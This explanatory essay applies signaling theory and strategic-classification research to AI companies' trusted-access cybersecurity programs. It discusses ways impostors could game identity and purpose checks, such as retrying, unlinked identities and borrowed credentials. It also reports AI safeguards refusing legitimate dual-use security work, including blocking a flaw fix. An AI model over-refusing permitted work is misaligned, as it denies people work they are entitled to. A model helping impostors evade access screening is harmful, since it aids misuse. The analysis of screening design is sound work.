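# How Applicants Adapt to Opaque Screening Criteria, and What That Implies for AI Access Programs

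## What is opaque screening, and how do applicants adapt to it?

Opaque screening means admitting or refusing people by rules they cannot fully see. Consular officers screen visa applicants this way, as do research funders, lenders and the agencies that grant security clearances. AI companies have recently started doing it too. Their public models block some requests in fields such as cybersecurity, where the same knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders, but OpenAI and Anthropic now offer users who pass a check models that block less. Applicants try to guess what the screener wants and to show it, which they can sometimes do without having it.

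A security researcher at a Forbes Top 100 company ran into such a check at OpenAI and described it in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on the OpenAI user forum. Trusted Access for Cyber, now also called Daybreak, gives vetted users OpenAI models with fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic had already admitted the researcher to its equivalent program instantly. The researcher also passed OpenAI's identity check, which an outside company called Persona runs, but then received the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this ..."

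The "or" in that sentence joins two problems with different remedies, failing to prove who you are and being the wrong sort of applicant, and the researcher had no way to learn which one applied. Support staff replied that they could neither override the result nor explain it, and that the program allowed no retries or appeals, although the web page showed a prompt to try again. A colleague on the same team got in after a few attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected a software fault, perhaps set off by an earlier application on the wrong form. That may well be right, but OpenAI's checks may also have turned something up. OpenAI withholds the reason as a matter of policy, telling refused applicants that its staff cannot provide "details about the checks behind the result".

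A screen is a procedure that admits or refuses applicants based on evidence about a quality the screener cannot observe directly. OpenAI cannot observe the researcher's future conduct, so it relies on signals, meaning anything an applicant shows or does that the screener takes as evidence of the hidden quality. A passport and an employer's name are both signals. Applicants also send signals without knowing it, which is why the researcher wondered about that first form. Opaque criteria are decision rules that the screener does not tell applicants, or tells them only in general terms.

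Gaming means changing the signal without changing the quality it is meant to indicate. It can be done without lying, as when a candidate rehearses a truthful interview answer, and suitable applicants do it too. Signalling skill is the ability to produce the signals a screener rewards, whatever one's real quality, and many honest people have it.

### Three things people call "opaque"

People tend to call screening "opaque" regardless of what the screener hides. Some screeners don't publish their rule. Others publish a standard but apply it by judgment and explain little or nothing about how they decided. Others publish the standard but run secret checks, so applicants know what counts but not where the screener is looking.

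Credit scores come closest to an unpublished rule. FICO, whose scores are common in American lending, names the broad factors and their rough weights but keeps the formula secret. American visitor visas combine published law with unexplained judgment. Applicants must persuade a consular officer that they do not intend to immigrate, and those who are refused usually get little more than a reference to the statute. Grant panels are similar, since funders publish their criteria and often send back reviewers' comments, but applicants seldom learn exactly how a panel turned opinions into a ranking. Security clearances involve secret checks. The US government publishes the guidelines officials use to judge a person's reliability, but applicants do not know everything investigators have looked up or whom they have asked.

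The AI programs combine judgment with secret checks. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, listed reasons the company might reject an organization, including the organization's line of work and the risk that someone diverts the capabilities elsewhere, but not how much weight each reason carries. OpenAI likewise names broad factors, such as identity, risk and intended use, but does not disclose its checks.

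How applicants adapt depends on what the screener hides. If a rule is unpublished but results come back often enough, applicants can experiment and see what changes the result. If judges don't explain their decisions, applicants turn to people who have already succeeded, or to advisers who claim to know the judges' tastes. If the checks are secret, leaving out an awkward fact is risky because the screener may already know it. Applicants can do all this without bad intentions. The researcher at OpenAI, for example, retried four or five times and compared notes with a colleague.

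### Five ways to adapt

The most welcome response to a screen is to acquire the quality it tests for. For example, a tenant with a history of late rent sets up a standing order and pays on time for two years, so the next landlord sees a record that is both better and accurate. This harms nobody, and a good screen will lead many applicants to respond this way.

An easier way to adapt is to polish the application. A job applicant has a friend rewrite the covering letter and practises answers to likely questions. The employer is worse off if this gets someone hired who cannot do the work, and if there is only one job, a better candidate with a plainer letter loses it. But polish can also help an awkward applicant get a true message across, which benefits the employer. Polishing is hard to police because it seldom breaks any rule, and the helpful and harmful versions look the same from the outside.

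A teenager who enters a bar with an older cousin's ID has borrowed someone else's credentials. This harms the screener directly, because it assessed one person and admitted another. The card is genuine, so inspecting it more closely will not help, and the doorman has to compare the photo with the teenager's face. People also buy credentials, as when a student pays a stranger to sit an exam. Anyone who later relies on the certificate is misled about the student's ability.

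Applicants also hide unfavourable facts. A driver who leaves an accident out of an insurance application, for example, gets a lower premium than the risk warrants. The insurer bears the cost at first, then spreads it across everyone else, including drivers who already pay more because they reported their accidents. The screener's loss depends on whether the hidden fact is relevant to the quality it is screening for. If it asks about irrelevant facts, applicants mostly learn to withhold information.

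Finally, some people do not apply, such as a nurse who meets most but not all of the requirements in a job advertisement. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), by an engineer who writes as techtipsy, describes a similar reaction to an AI program. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had found an easily repaired security flaw in the engineer's own product when the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could apply for an exemption, but objected to waiting for days, handing over a passport or ID card, losing special terms on data retention, and possibly being refused at the end. The block may have been a mistake, since the latest version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists patching known issues among the tasks that need no approval. The program's figures do not include engineers who give up before applying.

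A screen works when it deters a criminal from applying, but it can also deter honest people. At first, that harms only them and whoever depends on their work. Later, it can make the screener's job harder by raising the base rate, which is the share of bad actors among all applicants before any screening. Suppose 1,000 people would apply and ten of them mean harm, a base rate of 1%. If the forms and delays drive off half of the 990 honest people and none of the ten, the base rate roughly doubles, to ten in 505, before the program has admitted or refused anyone.

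### What an access program has to judge

A landlord mainly wants to know whether a tenant will pay the rent. An AI company's trusted-access program, which gives vetted users models with fewer restrictions in a risky field, has to judge legitimacy, which has three separate parts. Applicants must be who they claim to be, have an acceptable purpose, and be able to keep others from using their access. An applicant can meet any two of these requirements and fail the third. A thief with a valid passport and a well-secured account fails on purpose, while an honest researcher who has proved her identity may still lose her account to someone else because she reused an old password.

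Identity is the easiest of these to check because someone other than the applicant holds the evidence or can confirm it. Governments issue passports, and registries list companies. The ability to safeguard access is also partly checkable. OpenAI requires individual applicants to register a physical security key, a small device needed for signing in, and can verify the key's model from signed information the key supplies. An applicant who buys a key only to pass the screen still becomes harder to hack, so trying to look more secure also makes the applicant more secure. Other safeguards rest on the applicant's word, as when an organization attests that it runs background checks. A security key also doesn't stop a user from choosing to share results with a friend.

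Purpose is harder to judge because defenders and attackers often do the same things. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a July 2026 help page that the company has since replaced, lists activities with legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, as "high risk dual use". The safeguards block these activities unless the company has approved the user. Such blocks do affect legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's security partners complained that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use questions. Intent and authorization separate permitted acts from forbidden ones, and OpenAI writes its abuse policy in those terms. A tester with the owner's consent may break into a server, but someone without that consent may not, even if both type identical requests.

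So the screener has to learn about the applicant's intentions and about an agreement with a third party who is not present. It mostly has to rely on the applicant's own statements, which it cannot readily check. Better evidence exists for related facts. A certificate in penetration testing, which means breaking into systems on their owners' behalf, shows that its holder has the skill but not how they intend to use it. A letter from a client is more relevant, but it covers only one job. Applicants' purposes can also change after the decision, so an application form is poor evidence of what they will want months later.

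Programs can partly get around this by watching what people do once admitted. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, sorts the technical mechanisms into identity checks, controls on what the model will do for each user, and monitoring of use. Monitoring comes closest to checking purpose, but it works only after admission. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data for monitoring, one of the terms techtipsy resented.

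### Two ways to be wrong

AI companies are quickly building access programs that screen strangers for legitimacy, the central part of which is almost impossible to observe. The question is whether these programs will end up selecting people who are good at signalling legitimacy instead of people who are legitimate, and which designs would resist that. Visa offices, grant panels, lenders and clearance agencies have faced the same problem for decades, so their experience is the obvious place to look for an answer, allowing for differences in stakes and applicants.

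Any assessment of screening has to count two kinds of error. A false admission gives a model that refuses fewer requests to someone who means harm. A false refusal keeps out someone the program should have admitted. For a nuclear site, a false refusal might be the safer mistake, but in cybersecurity the refused applicant may be the person who would have repaired a flaw, while the attacker, as techtipsy complains, can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. Given the same evidence, a stricter rule generally reduces false admissions but increases false refusals. OpenAI concedes that its identity and use-case requirements "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and Anthropic wrote in July that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly".

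Both kinds of error are hard to see from outside, because a false admission looks like any other until someone detects the misuse, and a false refusal looks correct as long as the reasons stay hidden. In August 2026 a technical fault at OpenAI cut off some people it had already approved, as users reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. The company acknowledged the fault and asked them to verify again. One user who did so, after more than a month of trouble-free access, received a "definitive eligibility result" of ineligible, according to *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). The new decision may be correct, since OpenAI judges reapplications under its current requirements, which may have changed, but it could equally be a result of the same fault. Another user in the thread exchanged more than twenty messages with automated support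 and, on its advice, turned on stronger account security, logged out and in, and verified again, then learned that nobody could change the account's status or say what it was.

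## When does a screen reward skill at applying instead of legitimacy?

An access program that cannot see its own mistakes can still work out which of its requirements are likely to cause them. The theory for doing this began with hiring. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked why an employer who cannot observe ability should learn anything from a diploma. He answered that a diploma is informative only if it is easier for able people to get, taking time, strain and money together. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would respond to the promise of a better job in the same way, and the employer could not tell them apart.

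### What a signal has to cost

Spence considers two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Education doesn't make either kind more productive, but y units of it cost a less able worker y and a more able worker y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* units is more able, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. A less able worker who gets y* units ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is more than 1. A more able worker who does so ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is less than 2. So with any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more able workers get the education, and the employer's belief is correct. More generally, if a unit of education costs the less able a₁ and the more able a₂, the threshold must lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. If the two costs are equal, no threshold separates the two groups.

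Economists call the general version the single-crossing condition. Write C(a, θ) for what it costs an applicant of quality θ to send a signal of strength a. The condition is

∂²C/∂a∂θ < 0

The condition is that making the signal a little stronger costs a better applicant less than a worse one. The usual textbook cost function, C = a/θ, meets it because doubling an applicant's quality, θ, halves the cost of sending the same signal, a.

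For trusted access, θ is legitimacy, which is easier to treat as yes or no. A requirement separates the two kinds of applicant if meeting it to get access is worthwhile for a legitimate applicant but not for an impostor (here, anyone the program should refuse). An email account at an established company comes close, because an employee already has one, while an outsider would have to break in or get a job there. But as models improve, access becomes worth more to attackers, and a requirement that used to deter them may stop doing so.

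Making a screen more demanding can raise applicants' costs without making it more informative. In Spence's example, raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 raises the able worker's cost from 0.55 to 0.95, and the employer learns nothing new. Spence also describes requirements that everybody meets. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, and the employer pays 1.5 to people with a certificate and 1 to people without. If the certificate costs even the less able under 0.5, everyone gets it and it conveys no information. The employer has no reason to drop it, because nobody applies without one and so the employer never sees evidence that its pay rule is wrong.

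In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) calculate how much of the benefit of being recognized as good applicants use up proving it. In the textbook case, the share is exactly half. If the signal does sort applicants and a harder test multiplies everyone's burden by the same factor, neither making the test harder nor raising the reward changes that share. It falls if better applicants find the test easier by a wider margin, or if the reward rises less steeply with how good an applicant seems. So a company should not expect a more laborious application to reduce the share that honest applicants lose, or to make bad applicants easier to spot.

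A screen may fail to separate applicants even when legitimate ones can meet its requirements more easily than others. If people could get only one or three units of education, the less able would also find one unit worth getting, and three would not be worth it even for the able. A program that can ask only for a ticked box or a full outside audit may have the same problem with small security firms, since anyone can tick the box and the audit may cost a legitimate firm more than access is worth.

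### When a signal becomes cheap for everyone

On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for small jobs, workers send employers a short written proposal along with a bid. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the jobs they answered. Before language models such as ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it took effort and predicted whether the worker would complete the job, but it stopped predicting completion once the models spread.

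To see how that loss affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation removed the signal completely, so these figures probably overstate what had happened by then.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it gave some paying members a button that writes a tailored proposal. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%. The tool helped the weakest writers most, so it narrowed the differences between proposals that employers had relied on. Overall hiring and wages did not change over the following months, but employers began to give more weight to reputation scores, which summarize a worker's record on the site and are harder to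 fake. Those scores may be a worse guide to ability than proposals had been. Galdin and Silbert estimate that characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Capable newcomers are also at a disadvantage because they have no reputation yet.

### Two reasons for a strong signal

Spence's workers differ in ability, which alone determines how hard signaling is for them. Real applicants also differ in how good they are at applying. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies applicants with two hidden traits: their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action for show. A screener who sees a strong signal cannot tell which trait produced it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) points out that hidden differences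 in how easily people can game a screen make single crossing fail.

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, put the idea in one line:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the signal, η is the natural action and γ is gaming ability. The screener chooses β, the signal's weight in the decision. The last term, m, is larger when the signal is easier to manipulate or when applicants have more at stake.

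Suppose one applicant has a natural action of 6 and a gaming ability of 1, and another has 4 and 4. If mβ is 0.5, the first scores 6.5 and the second 6, which is the right order. If the stakes double, so that mβ is 1, the first scores 7 and the second 8, which reverses the order. Across a whole pool, if the two traits vary equally and independently, the signal explains 80% of the variation in natural action when mβ is 0.5, half when it is 1, and a fifth when it is 2. This is why Frankel and Kartik advise screeners to give manipulable evidence less weight than it seems to deserve.

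Gaming does no harm in this model if everyone is equally good at it, because every score rises by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Otherwise, the effect depends on who is better at gaming. Pupils at good schools often get both better teaching and more test practice, so a high mark is still informative. An online seller who buys fake reviews may well be selling worse goods. If so, giving reviews more weight makes ratings depend more on who buys reviews, and past some point a high rating is a sign of a worse seller.

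The 2019 paper also shows that letting additional observers see a signal can make it less informative to those who already use it. This matters if AI companies start accepting one another's approvals, because a credential accepted by five programs is more worth faking than one accepted by a single program.

### A thousand applicants

A hypothetical access program has 1,000 applicants, of whom 950 are legitimate and 50 are impostors. Among them, 600 legitimate applicants and 40 impostors are skilled at applying. One screen depends only on skill, passing 90% of skilled applicants and 30% of the rest. Another depends only on legitimacy, passing 80% of legitimate applicants and 20% of impostors.

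| Applicants | Number applying | Skill screen admits | Legitimacy screen admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, skilled | 600 | 540 | 480 |
| Legitimate, unskilled | 350 | 105 | 280 |
| Impostors, skilled | 40 | 36 | 8 |
| Impostors, unskilled | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| All legitimate | 950 | 645 | 760 |
| All impostors | 50 | 39 | 10 |
| Impostors' share | 5% | 5.7% | 1.3% |

The skill screen leaves the program with a higher share of impostors than if it had let everyone in. It keeps out 11 impostors but also refuses 305 legitimate people. Admitting 684 applicants at random would let in 34 impostors on average, compared with 39 under the screen. A refused applicant is slightly more likely to be legitimate than one picked at random from the pool, 96.5% against 95%.

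Staff would not notice this. They would see tidy applications from the people they admitted and careless ones from the people they turned away, and might well conclude that the screen was working. If they tightened it to pass 60% of skilled applicants and 10% of unskilled ones, they would admit 395 legitimate applicants and 25 impostors. Fewer impostors would get in, but their share of those admitted would rise to 6%, and the program would now refuse 555 legitimate people.

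The result depends on the assumption that 80% of impostors are skilled at applying and only 63% of legitimate applicants are. A gap like that is plausible, because impostors who are bad at forms may never apply and those who do apply have a motive to practise, while honest engineers fit the form in between other work. But many would-be abusers are probably careless and impulsive. If only 20 of the 50 impostors were skilled, the skill screen would admit 27 of the 50, and their share of those admitted would fall to 4%. Unless a program knows roughly which group applies better, it can't tell whether rewarding polish helps or hurts.

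### A test for any requirement

A single requirement can be tested the same way as the two screens, by asking how much more likely a legitimate applicant is to meet it than an impostor is.

ratio = P(meets it, if legitimate) ÷ P(meets it, if an impostor)

A screen's likelihood ratio is the share of legitimate applicants it passes divided by the share of impostors it passes. Multiplying the odds before screening by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The pool starts with 19 legitimate applicants for each impostor. The legitimacy screen passes 80% of legitimate applicants and 20% of impostors, a ratio of 4, so the group it admits has 76 legitimate users for each impostor. The skill screen passes 68% of legitimate applicants and 78% of impostors, a ratio of 0.87, so the odds drop to about 16.5 to 1. A requirement with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however much work it involves.

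A requirement can work well against one kind of illegitimate applicant and be useless against another. A passport check works well against people using a false name but does nothing to stop a thief with a valid passport, so programs need to judge a requirement separately for each part of legitimacy.

The ratio also leaves out false refusals. If 30% of legitimate applicants and 1% of impostors hold some rare credential, the ratio is an excellent 30, but a program that required the credential would turn away 665 of the 950 legitimate applicants.

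A program that adds requirements can multiply their ratios only when an impostor who passes one requirement is no more likely than other impostors to pass the next. Two such requirements, each with the pass rates of the legitimacy screen, would admit 608 legitimate applicants and two impostors. But a personal statement, a cover letter and an interview may all reward the same talent. If the applicants who pass the skill screen go through a second one just like it, the impostors' share rises again, from 5.7% to 6%.

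Programs also have to expect the ratio to change once applicants know that a requirement counts, as it did for tailored proposals. Björkegren and colleagues tried to predict such changes in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, paying them to alter their phone habits and estimating how hard each habit was to change. Participants found it easier to change how much they called and texted others than how much others contacted them, and easier to send extra texts than to make extra calls. Incoming calls depend on someone else's cooperation. For the same reason, hard evidence, which someone other than the applicant holds or can confirm, is more difficult to fabricate than self-description.

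### When skill at applying is worth having

Perhaps screeners should not mind rewarding skill at applying, since working out what an institution wants and supplying it is useful in most jobs. Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2014), in *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?*, gave mock interviews to 97 people who had jobs and were preparing to apply for others. They then asked each person to name the quality that each question was meant to test, which the interviewers had not disclosed. The better guessers did better in the interviews, and their supervisors, who did not know the interview results, also rated them higher at work. Ingold and colleagues argue that jobs have unstated criteria too, so the same ability helps in both places. According to a digest in *The Psychologist* of related work by Martin Kleinmann and others, removing the guessing skill from a test gives employers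 a cleaner measure of the qualities they chose, but a weaker prediction of how well the person will do the job.

The study is small, and supervisors' ratings may partly reflect a talent for guessing what supervisors like. Still, the argument is sound where the job calls for the skill. In Frankel and Kartik's 2021 model, the screener can value gaming ability as well as the natural action. If the two traits are unrelated and m is 1, a screener who puts more than about 38% of the weight on gaming ability should make decisions more sensitive to the signal, not less. If m is 2, the threshold is 50%.

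An AI company seems unlikely to get near those figures when it judges purpose. Competence helps defenders, but a competent impostor with an unrestricted model can also do more harm than a clumsy one. Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation can improve a screener's predictions if the people it wants can manipulate a feature and the others cannot. In the most favourable case, where no impostor has any skill at applying, the skill screen in the example would admit 15 impostors, a share of 2.3%. That is better than no screen but still worse than the legitimacy screen, and it would refuse the same 305 legitimate applicants.

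Another defence of a long application process is that it tests commitment. Someone who waits a week and fills in a long form presumably has a use for the access, and the form will put off the idly curious. This helps if legitimate users want access more than impostors do, since they may then persist when impostors give up, even if applying is equally hard for both. But techtipsy, the engineer who would not apply for an exemption, gave up despite having a real product to fix, while an attacker expecting a large payoff could easily tolerate the delay.

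The argument is stronger for the part of legitimacy that concerns keeping others from using an applicant's access, because that partly depends on administrative care. A firm that can explain promptly and consistently who holds its accounts, and what happens to those accounts when staff leave, probably manages them properly, unless it paid someone else to fill in the form.

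## Does keeping the criteria secret reduce gaming?

A requirement can become less informative once applicants know that it counts, so screeners have a reason to keep it secret. Secrecy reduces gaming while applicants don't know the criteria, but they usually learn at least some of them. Some screens make more mistakes when applicants know only part of the rule than when they know all of it.

### How applicants learn a secret rule

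Applicants can learn a good deal about secret criteria from other people's results. Someone who knows five friends' finances, and which of them got a loan, can roughly guess the lender's rule. Larger groups can do this systematically. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to work out SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring formula, according to *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021). Some screeners reveal old rules themselves. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) mentions universities that publish past cutoff scores, which give this year's applicants a rough target.

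Application forms also reveal criteria, because applicants can infer from a question that the answer matters. Björkegren and colleagues cite research from Indonesia, where a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% to look less wealthy.

Advisers learn faster than applicants because they see more cases. A consultant who has handled 200 applications can compare the successes with the failures, while each client sees only one result. Free advice is also plentiful, though much of it may be wrong. In 2020 Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". A former insider who spent years applying the rule already knows it, and that knowledge stays accurate until the screener changes the rule.

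Applicants can also experiment. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the Kenyan study, retells a 2015 Bloomberg story about a lender that judged borrowers by their phone records. A fraudster studied the lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, which presumably made him look like 30 customers. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

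### What repeated attempts are worth

Even an applicant who learns nothing from a refusal gains by trying again. If an impostor has a 10% chance of getting through each time, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

That comes to 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. The screener still judges nine out of ten of these applications correctly, so its accuracy per application would not reveal the problem.

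Retries also help honest applicants, but unlimited retries would make the legitimacy screen in the earlier example almost useless. That screen passes 80% of legitimate applicants and 20% of impostors, a ratio of 4. If everyone who fails may try once more, and the second result is independent of the first, it passes 96% of legitimate applicants and 36% of impostors, a ratio of 2.7. After ten independent tries, it passes nearly every legitimate applicant and 89% of impostors, a ratio of 1.1.

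This arithmetic assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, as it might if a different officer could read the file each time. But if one impostor in ten has a record that always fools the screener, and the other nine have records that never do, an impostor gains nothing by applying ten times instead of once.

A screener that links identities can count an earlier refusal against a returning applicant, or decline to look again, so repeated attempts are no longer independent. Even if it recognizes a returning impostor only half the time, barring them for good when it does cuts their chance of getting in within ten attempts from 65% to 18%. The thirty SIM cards were worth the trouble because they kept the lender from connecting the attempts. Linking does less against an organized group, which can put forward ten different people, each making a real first attempt. The screener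 would have to notice that the ten know each other.

### A model of applicants who know the rule

Computer scientists use the term "strategic classification" for the study of rules that people game. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues set out the standard model in 2016. Ghalme and colleagues restate it, then ask what changes when the rule is secret.

The screener first announces a rule, f, which assigns +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse) to every set of features x that an applicant might show. Each applicant also has a true quality, h(x), which is +1 or −1 and which gaming does not change. An applicant can switch from features x to features u at a cost c(x, u), which the screener knows. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant and refusal −1, so turning a refusal into an approval is worth 2. Applicants whom the rule would refuse therefore make the lowest-cost change that wins approval, as long as it costs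 less than 2. All other applicants keep their original features.

Write Δ_f(x) for the features the applicant ends up showing. The screener's error is then

err(f) = P[h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f(x))]

or the chance that its decision about the altered application disagrees with the applicant's true quality. The screener chooses f to make this as small as possible, allowing for the changes that f itself will provoke.

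Suppose applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, those above 50 are qualified, and everyone is willing to inflate their score by up to 10 points to be approved. If the screener sets the bar at 50, everyone above 40 gets in, so 10% of all applicants are unqualified people who are approved. If it sets the bar at 60, everyone above 50 can reach it and nobody below 50 can, so it makes no mistakes. But qualified applicants between 50 and 60 have to inflate their scores to get the approval they deserve. The example assumes that everyone can inflate their score equally well, so it leaves out the differences in gaming ability that reversed the ranking in Frankel and Kartik's model.

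### What happens when applicants have to guess

Hardt and his colleagues assumed that applicants know the rule because they thought it would get out anyway. "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem," they wrote. Many real screeners, though, raise their bar to allow for gaming and also keep it secret. Ghalme and colleagues study a firm that does this, trusting that applicants' guesses will be close enough, and call it optimistic.

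Suppose the bar is at 60 and applicants believe it is at 58. Those between 58 and 60 do nothing, and those a little lower raise their scores to 58 and stop. The screener refuses them all, including all the qualified people originally below 60, who make up 10% of applicants. The guess was wrong about only the 2% of applicants between 58 and 60, but it led to five times as many mistakes because everyone who raised their score stopped in that gap. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants believe the bar is at 62, most qualified people below the bar overshoot and pass, and only those between 50 and 52 give up because raising their scores that far doesn't look worth it.

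The price of opacity is the extra error a screener makes by hiding its rule, compared with publishing it. Writing f̂ for the rule that applicants imagine, and err(f, f̂) for the screener's error when they respond to that instead of to f, it is

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

In the example the price is 10 percentage points when applicants guess 58 and 2 points when they guess 62.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in this model, secrecy can change an applicant's result only from approval to refusal. Secrecy therefore raises the error rate by the share of applicants who are qualified and lose approval, minus the share who are unqualified and lose it. The unqualified share cannot be larger than the open rule's error rate, since approving those people was already a mistake. So if an open rule gets 3% of applicants wrong and secrecy changes the result for 10%, at most 3 of those 10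 points are corrections and at least 7 are new mistakes, which raises the error rate by at least 4 points. In general, secrecy must make the screen less accurate whenever it changes the results of more than twice the share of people that the open rule gets wrong. Below that level, it can make the screen more accurate.

The measure treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which may not suit an access program. Suppose secrecy turns away 90 legitimate applicants and 10 impostors whom an open rule would have admitted. By this measure, secrecy has caused a net increase of 80 errors. A company that thinks one false admission is as bad as ten false refusals would still find secrecy slightly better.

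Ghalme and colleagues first used artificial data to test how much secrecy can increase screening errors. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants saw only a few other people's results. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen 100, even though their guesses about the criteria were by then almost perfect. It stayed so high because 48% of the artificial applicants were qualified but had to raise their scores to pass, and guessing the passing score even slightly too low left them just short.

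They then used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. The records included six features that borrowers can influence, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries, and Prosper's own risk scores, which they used to measure who deserved a loan. With no gaming, a simple rule was right 84% of the time. A rule designed to allow for gaming did about as well when the simulated applicants knew it. When applicants had to guess the rule from a few other people's results, accuracy fell by about 9 points, which was as bad as if nobody had responded to it. Even with 4,096 examples each, far more than any real borrower could collect, accuracy was still about 4 points lower. After about 1,000 examples, most applicants were changing the right features, but many didn't change them enough.

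When applicants saw the fewest examples, the secret rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom the open rule would have approved. That share fell as applicants saw more examples, so secrecy hurt poorly connected applicants most. Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's friendship records to let some simulated borrowers learn from their friends and their friends' friends. One borrower would have got a loan if she had left her application alone, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she guessed the rule wrong, altered her application and lost the loan. Another could have qualified with little effort but believed that it would take too much effort to try.

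The loan records are real, but the applicants' behaviour is simulated, and they do the least they think will pass. Real people would probably leave a margin. If the applicants who guessed 58 in the example aimed for 61, wrongful refusals would drop from 10% of applicants to 1%. The Prosper figures therefore probably overstate the harm of secrecy for applicants who know roughly what counts.

### A field experiment in Kenya

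The Kenyan experiment used real people as applicants. Phone-based lenders are common in Kenya, where 27% of adults had such a loan when the study began. These lenders decide whom to lend to partly from data their apps collect on how people use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that recorded similar data from their participants. Financial regulations barred them from making loans, so the app paid people according to how closely their phone use matched that of, say, a high earner or an intelligent person.

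In the early weeks participants received a flat payment, which let the researchers observe their normal behavior. The app then paid them to change one randomly chosen habit at a time, for example by offering 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assume that each extra action costs steadily more, so that *a* extra actions cost ½*ca*² cents. A person paid one cent per action will therefore do 1/*c* more of them. The table gives *c* for six habits, as estimated in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, and the response it implies.

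| Habit | Cost, c | Extra actions a week if each earns one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls made that nobody answers | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Number of people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Averages were much harder to change than counts. Each extra second of average evening call length cost nearly 20,000. People in the top tenth for gaming ability found it at least twice as easy to change their habits as those in the bottom tenth, and self-reported skill with technology explained only a little of that difference.

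In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to anyone it classed as a high earner or as having some other trait. Some participants knew only that. Others also saw the payment formula in plain words, with sliders that calculated what different amounts of calling and texting would earn, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). The app used one of two kinds of rule. The standard kind fitted people's normal behaviour as closely as possible, while the other allowed for gaming by giving less weight to habits that people could easily change. For income, the standard rule paid for calls made and deducted money for texts sent. The other rule deducted almost three quarters less for texts sent and gave no weight to texts received.

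The table shows the average gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all the traits.

| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built to allow for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%. When disclosed, the rules built to allow for gaming did 9.3% worse than the standard rules did in secret, and 11% worse than their own results in secret. In the 2020 draft, which covered fewer traits, the 9.3% figure was about 8%. Both estimates are uncertain, and the standard error of the 9.3% is more than four percentage points.

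Secrecy worked here largely because people were bad at guessing what the rule rewarded. Among participants who did not see the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who did. People who tried to look rich without knowing the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, if they changed anything, but the rule rewarded the opposite.

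This experiment was close to the best case for secrecy. Each challenge lasted a week and paid a few dollars, and the researchers never gave anyone a secret challenge for a trait after showing them its formula. A borrower, by contrast, has months to ask around, and the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards took several months.

Björkegren and colleagues also found that a screener can estimate beforehand how much disclosing its rules would raise its error. It needs to know how people normally behave and how hard each habit is to change, and it can test many habits without revealing which ones count. Their model predicted that disclosing the more robust rules would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they observed.

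### When officials know the rule

In Colombia, after local officials learned how the rule that decided who qualified for social programs worked, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Björkegren and colleagues report this as the main finding of a 2011 study by the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes about families moving or hiding their assets, and even "borrowing and lending children".

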